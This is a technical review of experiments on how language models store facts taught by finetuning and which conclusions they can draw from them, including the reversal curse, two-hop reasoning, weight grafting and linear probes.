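Feng and colleagues name three kinds of component in this process. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components prepare the input that makes the informative ones respond, which here is a vector that identifies John Doe. Downstream components turn the retrieved city into the answer, using the old knowledge that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. The upstream and downstream components are the "extractive structures" of the title, and their own weight changes don't matter for the answer.

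A component is one MLP layer, or one of the several parallel heads in an attention layer, at one token position. The role of a component $C$ is found by changing one thing in the original model and measuring how much $R$, the log-probability of the correct answer, changes. The component's weights, input and output are $W_C$, $u_C$ and $z_C$. A prime marks a value from the finetuned model, and $R[a \leftarrow b]$ is the value of $R$ after setting $a$ to $b$.

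The informative score gives the component its finetuned weights and leaves the rest of the model alone:

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R .$$

If the correct answer becomes more likely, the weight change in this one place carries usable information about John Doe.

For the downstream score the component keeps its original weights, and its computation $f_C$ receives the input it would get if the earlier layers had their finetuned weights:

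$$D_C = R[z_C \leftarrow f_C(u'_C, W_C)] - R .$$

A high value means that old machinery can do something useful with new information.

The upstream score compares how much a component matters before and after the later layers change. Let $z^*_C$ be the component's average output over the dataset. Putting this average in place of the actual output erases whatever is specific to the prompt. Then

$$U_C = \big(R[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\text{late}}] - R[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\text{late}},\, z_C \leftarrow z^*_C]\big) - \big(R - R[z_C \leftarrow z^*_C]\big).$$

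As a made-up example, suppose erasing the output lowers $R$ from $-4.0$ to $-4.1$ in the original model, but from $-1.0$ to $-3.0$ once the later layers have their finetuned weights. The score is then $2.0 - 0.1 = 1.9$, because the component has little effect on $R$ until there is a new fact for it to query.

Intervening on every component separately would take too long, so Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients, and for $U_C$ they used a related quantity that is cheaper to compute. The estimate of $I_C$ is the gradient of $R$ with respect to the weights, multiplied by the weight change. In the simplest case, with one linear layer, one training token, one test token and a single gradient step, the outer-product formula turns this into

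$$I_C \approx \eta\,(u_{\text{train}} \cdot u_{\text{test}})\,(\delta_{\text{train}} \cdot \delta_{\text{test}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the error signal at the layer's output. The first product is large where the training sentence and the question produce similar inputs, as they do at the name. The second is large where both call for the same change in the output. In training, moving the name's vector toward Tokyo makes "Tokyo" more likely. In the test, the same movement makes "Japanese" more likely only if later layers already convert Tokyo into Japanese. So whether a weight change supports an inference depends partly on machinery that the training sentence never touched.

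### Early layers and late layers

Feng and colleagues finetuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on invented facts that paired 20 common-sounding names, such as Grace Miller, with 20 cities at random. The training data had one sentence per name, repeated eight times. In the first-hop dataset, the new fact supplies the first step of a two-step inference. For example, the new fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo must be combined with the known fact that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. In the second-hop dataset, the new fact supplies the second step. The model is trained on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and tested on "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple is", so it must first identify the city as Tokyo.

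For first-hop facts, the informative scores were highest in the early and middle MLP layers at the name, and the downstream scores were highest in the late layers at the last token. For second-hop facts, the early and middle MLP layers at the landmark were upstream, and the late MLP layers at the last token were informative. Some late attention heads also held part of the information, although earlier studies had mostly attributed storage to MLP layers.

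Feng and colleagues checked the scores by finetuning the model again with some layers frozen. The numbers are mean ranks among 20 options, so 0 is perfect and about 9.5 is chance.

| Frozen layers | First-hop facts | First-hop implications | Second-hop facts | Second-hop implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
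| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model recalled every fact perfectly whichever layers finetuning could change, but its accuracy on the implications varied a great deal between runs. A fact stored in the late layers is of little use for the question about language, because the network retrieves Tokyo with few layers left to convert it to a language. A fact about Tokyo's mayor stored in the early layers is of little use for the question about the temple, because it is triggered by the word "Tokyo". That question doesn't contain the word, and the network works out the city only after the early layers.

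Freezing the early layers even improved the second-hop implications, from 1.80 to 0.50. Feng and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the layers share one error signal, so when the early layers are also trained, they reduce some of the loss and the late layers learn less of the fact. They conclude that editing methods should change a fact throughout the network, which is one position in a dispute over whether locating a fact helps to edit it.

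### How a model could acquire the machinery

When the model trains on where John Doe lives, the loss depends only on the word "Tokyo", yet the resulting change also helps the model answer a later question about language. Feng and colleagues propose that pretraining prepares the model for this. During pretraining, a model sometimes encounters an implication of a fact it has already learned. It can memorize the implication as a separate fact, or it can learn to retrieve the stored fact and derive the implication from it. The second solution can also work for facts it learns later.

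If this is right, the order of the training data should matter, because a model trained on an implication before the fact has nothing to retrieve. To test this, the researchers needed an implication that no model could have already learned, so they assigned random animals to the 20 cities and invented two relations. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on both kinds of sentence for 80 names, then on only the "dax" sentences for 20 other names, and tested whether it could name the right animals in the "wug" sentences for those 20.

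The experiment used the same training sentences in three orders: all facts first, all implications first, or the two mixed. In each order, the model saw every sentence eight times and learned the training sentences. It generalized to the 20 new names much better when the facts came first or the two kinds were mixed than when the implications came first. The content of the training data alone therefore probably doesn't determine what a model can infer.

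A second experiment tried to move the machinery from one model to another. In the facts-first order, the model should acquire the machinery in the second half of training, so the weight change over that half should contain it. Feng and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the facts $F$ and then on their implications, and took the difference between the final weights and the weights at the halfway point. They trained another copy on facts $F'$, in which the same 80 people had different cities, and added the difference to it:

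$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\,\text{Impl}\,F} - W_F).$$

Feng and colleagues call the reassigned pairs counterfactual, but the pairs don't contradict anything this copy had learned. The grafted model should give the new animals if the added weights convert cities into animals, and the old ones if they store only which animal goes with which name. As a control, the researchers added the weight change from training the original model on the implications without teaching it the facts.

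| Model | New animals | Old animals | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reassigned facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The graft and the control come from training on the same "wug" sentences but differ in whether the model already had the facts. Only the graft gives the new animals. The old animals also moved up to 3.30, which suggests that the model had memorized some of the implications while learning to derive them.

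These results depend on the training settings. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates at which generalization was most reliable. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, about three times the usual one, the model learned the facts just as well but did much worse on the implications. The effects were also weaker in Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b, where the best graft brought the new animals only to mean ranks between 3.7 and 5.2, and the old animals still ranked higher. Some generalization also occurred when the implications came first in training, which the hypothesis doesn't predict and which Feng and colleagues attribute to a mechanism they have not identified. The experiment also falls short of the claim about pretraining, because the model could already combine real facts before it saw any nonsense words. It shows how the model can learn a new kind of implication, but not how it first acquired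 the ability to combine facts.

Other work has also found that models need training in drawing implications from facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a transformer was trained for a long time on single facts and on two-hop combinations of some of those facts. It could then answer two-hop questions only about entities that had appeared in the combinations.

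The old knowledge that an inference relies on also matters. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, the paper that taught models "crab" for Paris and tested them on Munich, examined which known relations support such guesses. Before finetuning, it used a simple linear classifier to predict the answer to each relation, such as a place's continent, from 16 dimensions of the model's vector for the subject. Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with later generalization within each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. This fits the overlap formula, because if the vectors for Paris and Munich share a clear direction for Europe, a change that training makes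 for one will affect the other. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed how well a linear classifier could predict a relation and then measured the effect on generalization.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) proposes that the same mechanism produces both the correct implications and the hallucinations that follow from newly taught facts. When the training data pairs relations that really are connected, such as living in France and speaking French, the model infers correctly. But a model could presumably learn to infer "tiger" from "Tokyo" as readily as "Japanese", since in both cases it is only following an association.

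### Two routes to a recalled fact

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied at which token a model retrieves a finetuned fact in plain recall. A common method for this is activation patching, which replaces a vector inside the network with one from another run and records the effect on the answer. But the replacement also deletes everything that earlier layers had put into the vector. Nief and colleagues instead swapped weights, using the finetuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the others. This is possible because the network processes a prompt one token at a time and keeps what later tokens need for attention.

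Four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters were finetuned on about 10,000 short texts covering 1,000 invented films. Most of the reported results are for films with real actors. The models were tested on prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most probable next tokens. The models did nearly as well with finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token as they did with finetuned weights throughout. Accuracy was close to zero when the finetuned weights were used everywhere except those two places.

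Sometimes finetuned weights at just one of the two places were enough. In what Nief and colleagues call enrichment, finetuned weights add the new information to the actor's vector, and the original weights can read it out later. In what they call recall (a narrower use of the word than in the rest of this report), the original weights process the name and finetuned weights at the last token retrieve the co-star. This recall route was much stronger in the Gemma and Llama models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Unlike the other models, GPT-2 XL did fairly well with finetuned weights everywhere but the last token, which suggests a further route that Nief and colleagues did not explore.

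Finding the parts involved at the last token required a model that knew this kind of sentence but not the particular fact. The reversal curse, the failure to learn facts in reverse, made this possible. One copy of the model was trained on each pair of actors in a single order, so it learned the task but not the reversed fact. Another copy was trained on both orders. Moving weights from the second copy into the first showed that most of the fact lay in the MLP layers of the last quarter of the network and in the attention output matrices. The other parts of attention mattered for the task in general, but moving them made little difference to the particular fact.

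These places roughly match the ones Feng and colleagues found with different models and a different intervention. The match also shows why recall alone can be a poor guide to learning. A model can recall a co-star through either route, but the freezing experiment suggests that the late route would help little if the co-star were only the first step of a longer inference. Nief and colleagues did not test multi-step questions.

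A failure after grafting is harder to interpret than a success because the mixed models sometimes put most of their probability on words such as "the". Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture left the model uncertain. The separate routes were also weaker when the measure was stricter than the top five tokens, and in a test with 20 Wikipedia articles on films released after Gemma.

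Nief and colleagues were surprised that the results looked much the same for invented actors and for real actors and films with shuffled casts, such as Keanu Reeves in *The Departed*. This is weak evidence against the idea that contradicting facts complicate the test, because the main test prompts did not name the film. Reeves has had many co-stars, so a model can learn one more without suppressing an old answer, whereas learning a new location for the Eiffel Tower would require suppressing the old one.

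### Facts a model recalls but cannot use

The models of Feng and colleagues combined one new fact with one old one, and had only 20 new facts to learn. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models 1,000 facts at once and asked questions that joined two of them. For example, a model learned that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets this protein. The test question was which drug targets the genes or proteins that embryos express. (Failures to join two invented facts belong with the conclusions models draw from them.)

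After training with LoRA, six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97 to nearly 100% of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of the chained questions. Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap. Model size made little difference, and neither did the number of facts once there were at least 100. The models correctly answered 77 to 98% of questions that asked for something two entities had in common. But the answer to each of these questions was also the answer to a training question, so recall could explain much of the higher score.

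The facts were real but obscure, and came from databases on biomedicine and academic publications. Before training, the models gave the expected answer to 4 to 6% of the questions. This check for prior knowledge is weaker than it would be with invented facts. An embryo expresses many proteins, so a model could know a good deal about them and still not name the expected one. But prior knowledge should have helped with the chained questions, so it can't easily explain why the models failed on them.

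#### Moving a vector between layers

The models may have failed because they had never stored the facts in a usable form, or because the usable form was in the wrong layer. To distinguish these explanations, Dai and colleagues used self-patching. They ran the question through the model, copied the vector of the first entity ("embryo" in the example) from one layer, used it to replace the same entity's vector at another layer, and let the model continue. They tried every pair of layers. Self-patching adds no outside information, since the vector comes from the model's own processing of the same question.

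Accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, depending on the model and dataset. For the Qwen models on the biomedical facts, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | No intervention | Vector from an unrelated question | Written reasoning | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 18.4 | 28.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 19.4 | 39.0 | 50.4 |

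The figures for self-patching are an upper bound, because Dai and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the pair of layers. They counted a question as recovered if any pair gave that answer. A model with 28 layers therefore had 784 attempts per question, and some may have succeeded by luck. The control with vectors from unrelated questions shows that luck accounts for part of the gain. It probably understates how much, because it covered only one position per layer instead of every pair. Written reasoning, in which the model states the two steps before answering, didn't have this advantage, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It still came fairly close to self-patching for the largest of the three models.

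Two other findings make it unlikely that luck explains the whole gain. When Dai and colleagues took the vector from the original training question about the first fact, largely the same pairs of layers worked, with a correlation of 0.80. The successful pairs also followed a pattern in which the vector moved from an early or late layer into a middle one, where, according to Dai and colleagues, the model does its multi-step reasoning.

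In another set of runs, each model learned only the facts needed for one question, and the test was repeated after every epoch. With LoRA, the models could recall the facts after about 10 epochs. In the runs that eventually succeeded on the chained question, the models began answering it reliably about 5 or 6 epochs later. At the point where the models could first recall the facts, patching some pair of layers already restored the answer in 73% of these successful runs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 63% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the patch, the models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of the successful runs, respectively.

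Dai and colleagues suggest that the stored information gradually spreads to more layers as training continues, but that this spread often stops too early. It could stop because the training question requires only recall. Once the model gives the trained answer with near certainty, the error signal from the loss is close to zero and causes almost no further change.

#### A change to the training

If the problem is that a useful vector sits in the wrong layer, training could move it. Dai and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which compares the first entity's vector halfway through the network, $h^{\text{mid}}$, with its vector at three quarters of the depth, $h^{\text{late}}$:

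$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h^{\text{mid}} - h^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\text{late}} \rVert^2} .$$

The added term changes only the layers up to the middle one, so it pulls the middle vector toward the late one. This method, called layer-wise representation self-distillation, needs no chained questions in training and no patching afterward. With $\lambda = 1$, averaged over three runs, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5 to 16.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. The two Llama models gained less, from 8.9 to 10.6% and from 13.2 to 15.7%. Recall stayed at about 98%.

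This result supports the diagnosis better than self-patching does, because nobody chose a layer separately for each question. Applying the same extra loss to the tokens just before the entity brought no gain, so the loss doesn't help merely by making training harder. But the models still missed more than 80% of the chained questions, and about half or more even with the best patch for each question, so moving the first entity's vector evidently doesn't solve the whole problem.

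The second fact may be a remaining difficulty, because the model learned what targets IGFBP3 from a question that contained the name, and the chained question never mentions it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that finetuning stores a fact as an answer to give, while the second step of an inference needs it as an entity. The paper reports that facts stored as entities combine more often than facts the model already had. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly attributes second-step failures to a mismatch between the layers that represent an entity and those that reason about it.

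### What training shows by choosing the location

An editor such as ROME writes a fact into a layer that the experimenter has picked. The result can show what a model does with a fact in that layer, but it can't show whether training would have put the fact there. Feng and colleagues could test this by finetuning all the layers and afterwards resetting some to their original weights. When they reset the first 24, the mean rank for recalling first-hop facts rose from 0 to 5.10. When they reset the last 8, it stayed at 0. Training had therefore put most of what recall needed into the early and middle layers, even though the freezing experiment shows that the last 8 could have held the facts by themselves. (The comparison is uneven, since 24 layers are three times as many as 8.)

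Gradient training also takes many steps, so researchers can observe how learning progresses, which they can't do with an edit that writes the fact in one step. A model that trains on facts before their implications ends up different from one that trains on them in the opposite order. A model may also learn to recall a fact several epochs before it can use the fact in an inference, and the loss can fall to almost zero in between.

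The training setup still affects where a fact is stored. When Dai and colleagues taught models only the facts for one question, the two Qwen models answered about 60% of the chained questions correctly after full finetuning, but only about a third after LoRA. The two Llama models answered about 30% with either method. Feng and colleagues trained on a single sentence per fact and computed the loss only on the answer, whereas pretraining spreads a fact over varied documents and computes the loss on every token. Feng and colleagues' scores still agree with earlier studies of pretrained models, which found that the first step of a two-hop question happens in the early and middle layers at the entity, and the second in the late layers at the last token. This suggests that models retrieve finetuned facts through the same pathways as pretrained ones, at least in the settings where generalization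 worked.

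## Which conclusions models draw from invented facts

After learning an invented fact, a model can answer some questions about it almost perfectly and others no better than by guessing. Scores usually fall as questions become less similar to the training sentence, but similarity isn't the only factor. Models can often combine an invented fact with something they learned in pretraining, yet they generally fail to reverse one, even though reversal looks like the easier task.

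### New wordings

Finetuned models do best when a question only rewords the training sentence. Berglund and colleagues kept ten wordings of each question out of training, and their largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, still named nearly every celebrity from a description. It did worse when asked for descriptions, which are harder to match exactly. The gap was wider for the smallest GPT-3 model, trained on a larger dataset with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, which named 99.9% of the celebrities but matched 9.8% of the descriptions. The more varied training text may have lowered the second score by giving the model more ways to word a description.

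Still, finetuning can leave room for improvement even on rewordings. Lampinen and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on their invented world of nonsense animals and objects. Its score on reworded versions of the trained facts rose further when they added text that another prompt had derived from the same facts. (Models trained from scratch give the clearest evidence of how much variety in the training text matters.)

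### The Reversal Curse

The best-known failure concerns the order in which a fact is stated. Berglund and colleagues divided their invented celebrities into three groups of 30. In the first group, every training sentence put the name before the description, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington and her film. In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group had sentences in both orders, in separate documents, and was used only for training, so that the model could learn that facts in this dataset hold in both directions. With 30 paraphrases for each fact and order, the training set had 3,600 short documents.

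They finetuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, three times each, and asked about the first two groups in both directions. The largest model gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

They compared probabilities only for the first group, and the result was just as negative. In one run of the largest model, the right name had an average log-probability of −10.47 after the description (roughly 1 in 35,000), and a random name had −10.28 (roughly 1 in 29,000). None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. The right name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11 of them, but this probably means little, since all the runs used the same 30 facts. The random names also came from the finetuning set. If some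 of them came at the end of training sentences, finetuning would have made them more likely after any description, which could hide weak evidence that the model had learned the reversed fact.

Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the failure by varying the learning rate and batch size, switching to a Llama-1 model with 7 billion parameters, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents. In another experiment, they replaced the descriptions with instructions. Some models trained on sentences like "Answer this question with this answer", and others on sentences that put the answer before the question. Both training sets also included 1,000 of the questions followed by their answers, as demonstrations. On the remaining questions, Llama-1 models of three sizes scored above 80% if the instructions had put the question first and below 7% if they had put the answer first.

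Even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed 97 to 100% of the facts when the statement was in the prompt instead, after three worked examples. Berglund and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." lowers the loss by making the description more likely after the name. The update may therefore add information about the film to the vector for Barrington. Adding information about Barrington to the vector for the film would help with later questions, but it would not lower the loss on this training sentence.

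#### Why the invented names matter

In the paper's test on 1,000 real celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It named the child when given the parent for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

This looks like the same failure, but other explanations are possible. The reverse question always starts from the less famous person, and a model may be worse at retrieving facts from a name it has rarely seen. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule out the first. The contents of the training text are also unknown.

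The invented celebrities remove these difficulties because the training data contains no reversed sentences about the tested celebrities, and none of them is more famous than another. The two groups also serve as controls for each other. If descriptions were simply poor cues for names, the model should also have failed on the second group in the trained direction, but it scored 96.7% there. Similarly, if names were poor cues for descriptions, it should have failed on the first group in the trained direction. The model instead fails when the test reverses the order of the training sentence, whether the name or the description came first.

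The experiment is conclusive only for the setting Berglund and colleagues tested in 2023, finetuning GPT-3 and Llama-1 on short, unrelated sentences. Later experiments reproduced the failure in newer models, but it was weaker in one setting.

### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues compared finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on each dataset with putting the same dataset in the original model's prompt, which is known as in-context learning. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and the model got worse as the prompt got longer. They scored each possible answer by the likelihood the model assigned to it, without showing the model the options.

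The model could reverse nearly all of the celebrity facts from Berglund and colleagues when the facts were in the prompt, but plain finetuning failed again. The gap between prompting and finetuning was smaller on a set of 100 nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. To check whether the nonsense words were the reason, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names in the celebrity facts with nonsense, and the model did much worse with the facts in the prompt. So even when a new fact is in the prompt, a model uses it better if the words are familiar or at least look like names.

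Another experiment used syllogisms. Finetuning taught the model 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the model then had to pick the valid conclusion from six statements about the two terms the premises don't share. It picked correctly more often than guessing would, but much less often than when the premises were in the prompt. Some of the correct answers could also have come from association. A model that has often seen "All X include Y" followed by "All Y include Z" could produce "All X include Z" this way, though for most forms of syllogism the result would be wrong.

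#### Reversal inside a connected body of facts

In the richest test, Lampinen and colleagues finetuned a model on 2,200 short articles about the nonsense world of 110 categories. The model reversed some facts correctly, at a rate above chance. The researchers attribute this to other facts that can support the reversed one. For example, a model can get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird" by using the separate fact that eagles have wings, which connects eagles to birds in the direction the question needs.

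This qualifies the Reversal Curse but doesn't contradict it. When an invented celebrity has one film and no other facts, a model can reach the name only by reversing the trained sentence. When the invented facts are connected, the model may reach the correct answer another way, and the test no longer isolates reversal. Most facts in ordinary text are connected, so a model's failure on isolated facts may be a poor guide to how often it will fail on ordinary ones.

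Putting the articles in the prompt still gave better results than finetuning. The advantage was clear for reversals and syllogisms, but minimal for questions about categories that the articles described only by naming the larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else about these categories, and it did poorly with either method.

With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, finetuning worked better than putting the information in the prompt on some of the tests, including syllogisms. Finetuning also caught up with prompting in an experiment on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, where more training examples steadily improved the finetuned model but more examples in the prompt made little difference. All of these results come from one family of models released in 2024.

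#### Writing the conclusions into the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion from facts in its prompt but not from facts in its weights, an experimenter can have it draw the conclusion first and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence in the training data. They also gave it one document along with the whole dataset and asked it to write out what followed from them together. They added this text to the training data and finetuned as before. The finetuned model did better on every dataset than it did after plain finetuning, and on many tests it did better than the original model with the facts in its prompt.

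This works for anyone who wants a model to use new information. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the generated text states many of the reversed facts and the finetuned model only has to recall them. Finetuning did not teach the model to reverse facts. Berglund and colleagues had already used their third group to test whether a model can learn to do this from examples about other people, and it couldn't.

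The layout of the generated text also affected the results. If a document states the same fact in three wordings, the model can predict the later ones from the first, so they produce little error and the model learns little from them. Splitting such documents into separate sentences consistently helped. For the original articles without added text, splitting sometimes made the results worse.

### Joining two invented facts

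To answer a two-hop question, a model has to combine two facts through an entity they share. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 families, each described by facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They asked in which city Russ's spouse was born, to test whether a model can answer directly or only after writing out the intermediate step.

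For 450 of the families, the training data contained two separate facts, a marriage and a birthplace, and two versions of the two-hop question that combines them, one with a written explanation and one with only the answer. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. With 30 paraphrases of each item, this came to 68,580 questions and answers. The 450 families gave the models a good deal of help, because a model could learn from them how to combine the two facts and then apply this to the other 243.

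The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They recalled the separate facts, although this check reused questions from training. They answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but were at chance when they had to answer directly. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues restricted the output to valid answers, so badly formatted replies can't explain the failure. They also found that the loss on the correct answers was almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled between questions. Like the probability comparison for reversed names, this makes partial learning unlikely.

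Balesni and colleagues tried two changes to the training. The first forced the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones, the order the model needs to answer directly. This did not produce correct answers. The model's chance-level score had already suggested that order was not the whole problem, because placing the facts at random would put them in the right order about half the time, and the model should then get about half the questions right. The second change rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name internally while it read the question. The model learned to do this for the families in training but not for new ones.

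#### When the two facts appear together

Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions directly once both facts about a family appeared in the same training document. But Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that when a document mentions Russ, Hay and Showing in that order, training the model to predict "Showing" also strengthens a direct link from Russ to Showing. The model may therefore have learned the answer without combining the two facts. Extra sentences about the couple's height and hobbies did little harm. Facts about other families did more harm when placed between the two facts. With ten other families, accuracy returned to chance, though the loss stayed lower than for shuffled answers.

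The original model could also answer some of the questions when the prompt contained the facts about the relevant family and ten other families, in random order. The attention layers can then read both facts from the prompt, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either one from its weights.

#### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues then replaced the second fact with one the model had learned in pretraining. For example, they finetuned Llama 3 8B on the statement that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. They made 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of question. On average, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning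 first.

The model lacked about a third of the real facts, so perfect reasoning would have scored around 65%. The model scored a little under a third of that. Hints in the names may explain some of its score, at least where the invented fact is a country of birth. The paper's example of an invented person is Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose surname is Finnish, and its example of a country is Finland. But a surname gives no clue to a programming language, so such hints can't explain the result in general.

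This average seems much worse than Feng and colleagues' result for the languages spoken around 20 invented residents, where the model always ranked the right language first. The two studies used similar training, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Ranking 20 languages is easier than producing an exact answer, and the language of a well-known city is easier to get right than the year in which a programming language appeared. Balesni and colleagues report that accuracy varied widely between types of entity.

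The contrast with two invented facts is harder to explain, and Balesni and colleagues call it surprising. In preliminary experiments, they found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain it. They suspect that models represent finetuned facts differently from pretrained ones, but note that this alone would not explain why a mixed pair works.

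Their hypothesis for the failure offers a partial answer. It resembles the later argument that finetuning stores a fact as an answer to give, while the second step needs it as an entity. The model learns to answer "Hay" when asked for Russ's wife and to give a birthplace when asked about Hay, but no training example for the tested families required the two uses of the name to match. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads "Hay" as ordinary text. Pretraining has probably already solved it for Scala, since a large body of text mentions the language both as an answer and as a subject, often alongside other facts about it.

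The results of Dai and colleagues fit this explanation reasonably well. Their models also had to combine two newly taught facts and got some of the answers right, perhaps because the proteins and drugs were real. The family experiment also used unusually bad names. Balesni and colleagues wanted each name to be a single token, so they called people Hay, View and Walking and cities Showing and Nobody. These words already have strong meanings, and a vector that means "hay" in most contexts may be a poor way to refer to someone's wife. An experiment with ordinary invented names would show how much of the failure this caused.

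Tests on real facts can't settle whether models can combine two known facts without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, two-hop questions about real people and places, and counted only cases where the model knew both facts. Written reasoning helped almost all of the models, though it seemed to help larger ones less. But larger models may also have memorized more of the combined answers from their pretraining text.

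### Guessing from what known things have in common

The conclusions so far follow logically from the facts, but people also draw conclusions that are only likely. If a text describes a woman who grew up in France and writes her books in French, a reader will assume that French is her native language. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze call this statistical generalization and ask which of a model's existing facts support it.

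Their experiment starts from a relation the model already knows, such as which continent a place is on. They assign a random animal to each continent and train the model on the animals for some of the places. A model that learns "crab" for Paris should then answer "crab" for Munich, because both are in Europe. The prompts never mention continents, and they present each animal as an emblem in a novel to avoid contradicting real facts. Each fact appears in four wordings over 20 passes through the data. After training, all the models gave the right animal for every place they were trained on. The test uses other places and a fifth wording, and an answer counts as correct if the model gives the right animal a higher probability than the other animals used for that relation.

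No training sentence mentions Munich, so the model cannot recall the answer in this test and can succeed only by treating Munich like other places on its continent. In models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, some of the 70 relations generalized far better than others.

#### The probe

To predict which relations would generalize, they measured how easily one can read the original answer from the model's internal vectors before finetuning. They ran the original model on a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and took the vector $h$ at the word "Paris" in one layer. They then reduced it to 16 numbers,

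$$z_k = \frac{v_k^{\top}(h - \mu)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 16,$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector over the places, the $v_k$ are the 16 directions along which the vectors vary most, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread along each direction. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, computes a score for each continent as a weighted sum of these numbers and turns the scores into probabilities, $\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$. It can use only information that lies along straight directions in the vector. If the model stores the continent in some more tangled form, the probe will miss it.

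Mehri and Schütze split the places into ten parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other nine. They chose the layer using only those nine parts, and they never gave the probe any of the places from the final test. They then subtracted the score for always naming the most common continent. The result measures how linearly readable the relation is before the model is given any new fact.

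This number predicted later generalization well, but some simpler property could explain both. The model might know some relations better than others. Relations with fewer possible answers are easier to guess, relations with more places give both the probe and the finetuned model more examples, and places that appear often in text might have better vectors. Mehri and Schütze measured all four properties, counting how often each name occurs in a large public collection of training text. They then computed partial correlations by predicting readability and generalization from these controls and correlating the parts the controls did not predict.

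| Predictor of generalization | Correlation across relations (range over 11 models) |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, controlling for all four | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall of the original relation | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall on its own still has some predictive value, but much less. The correlation didn't depend on using animals. It stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when Mehri and Schütze, using one model, replaced them with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and locations.

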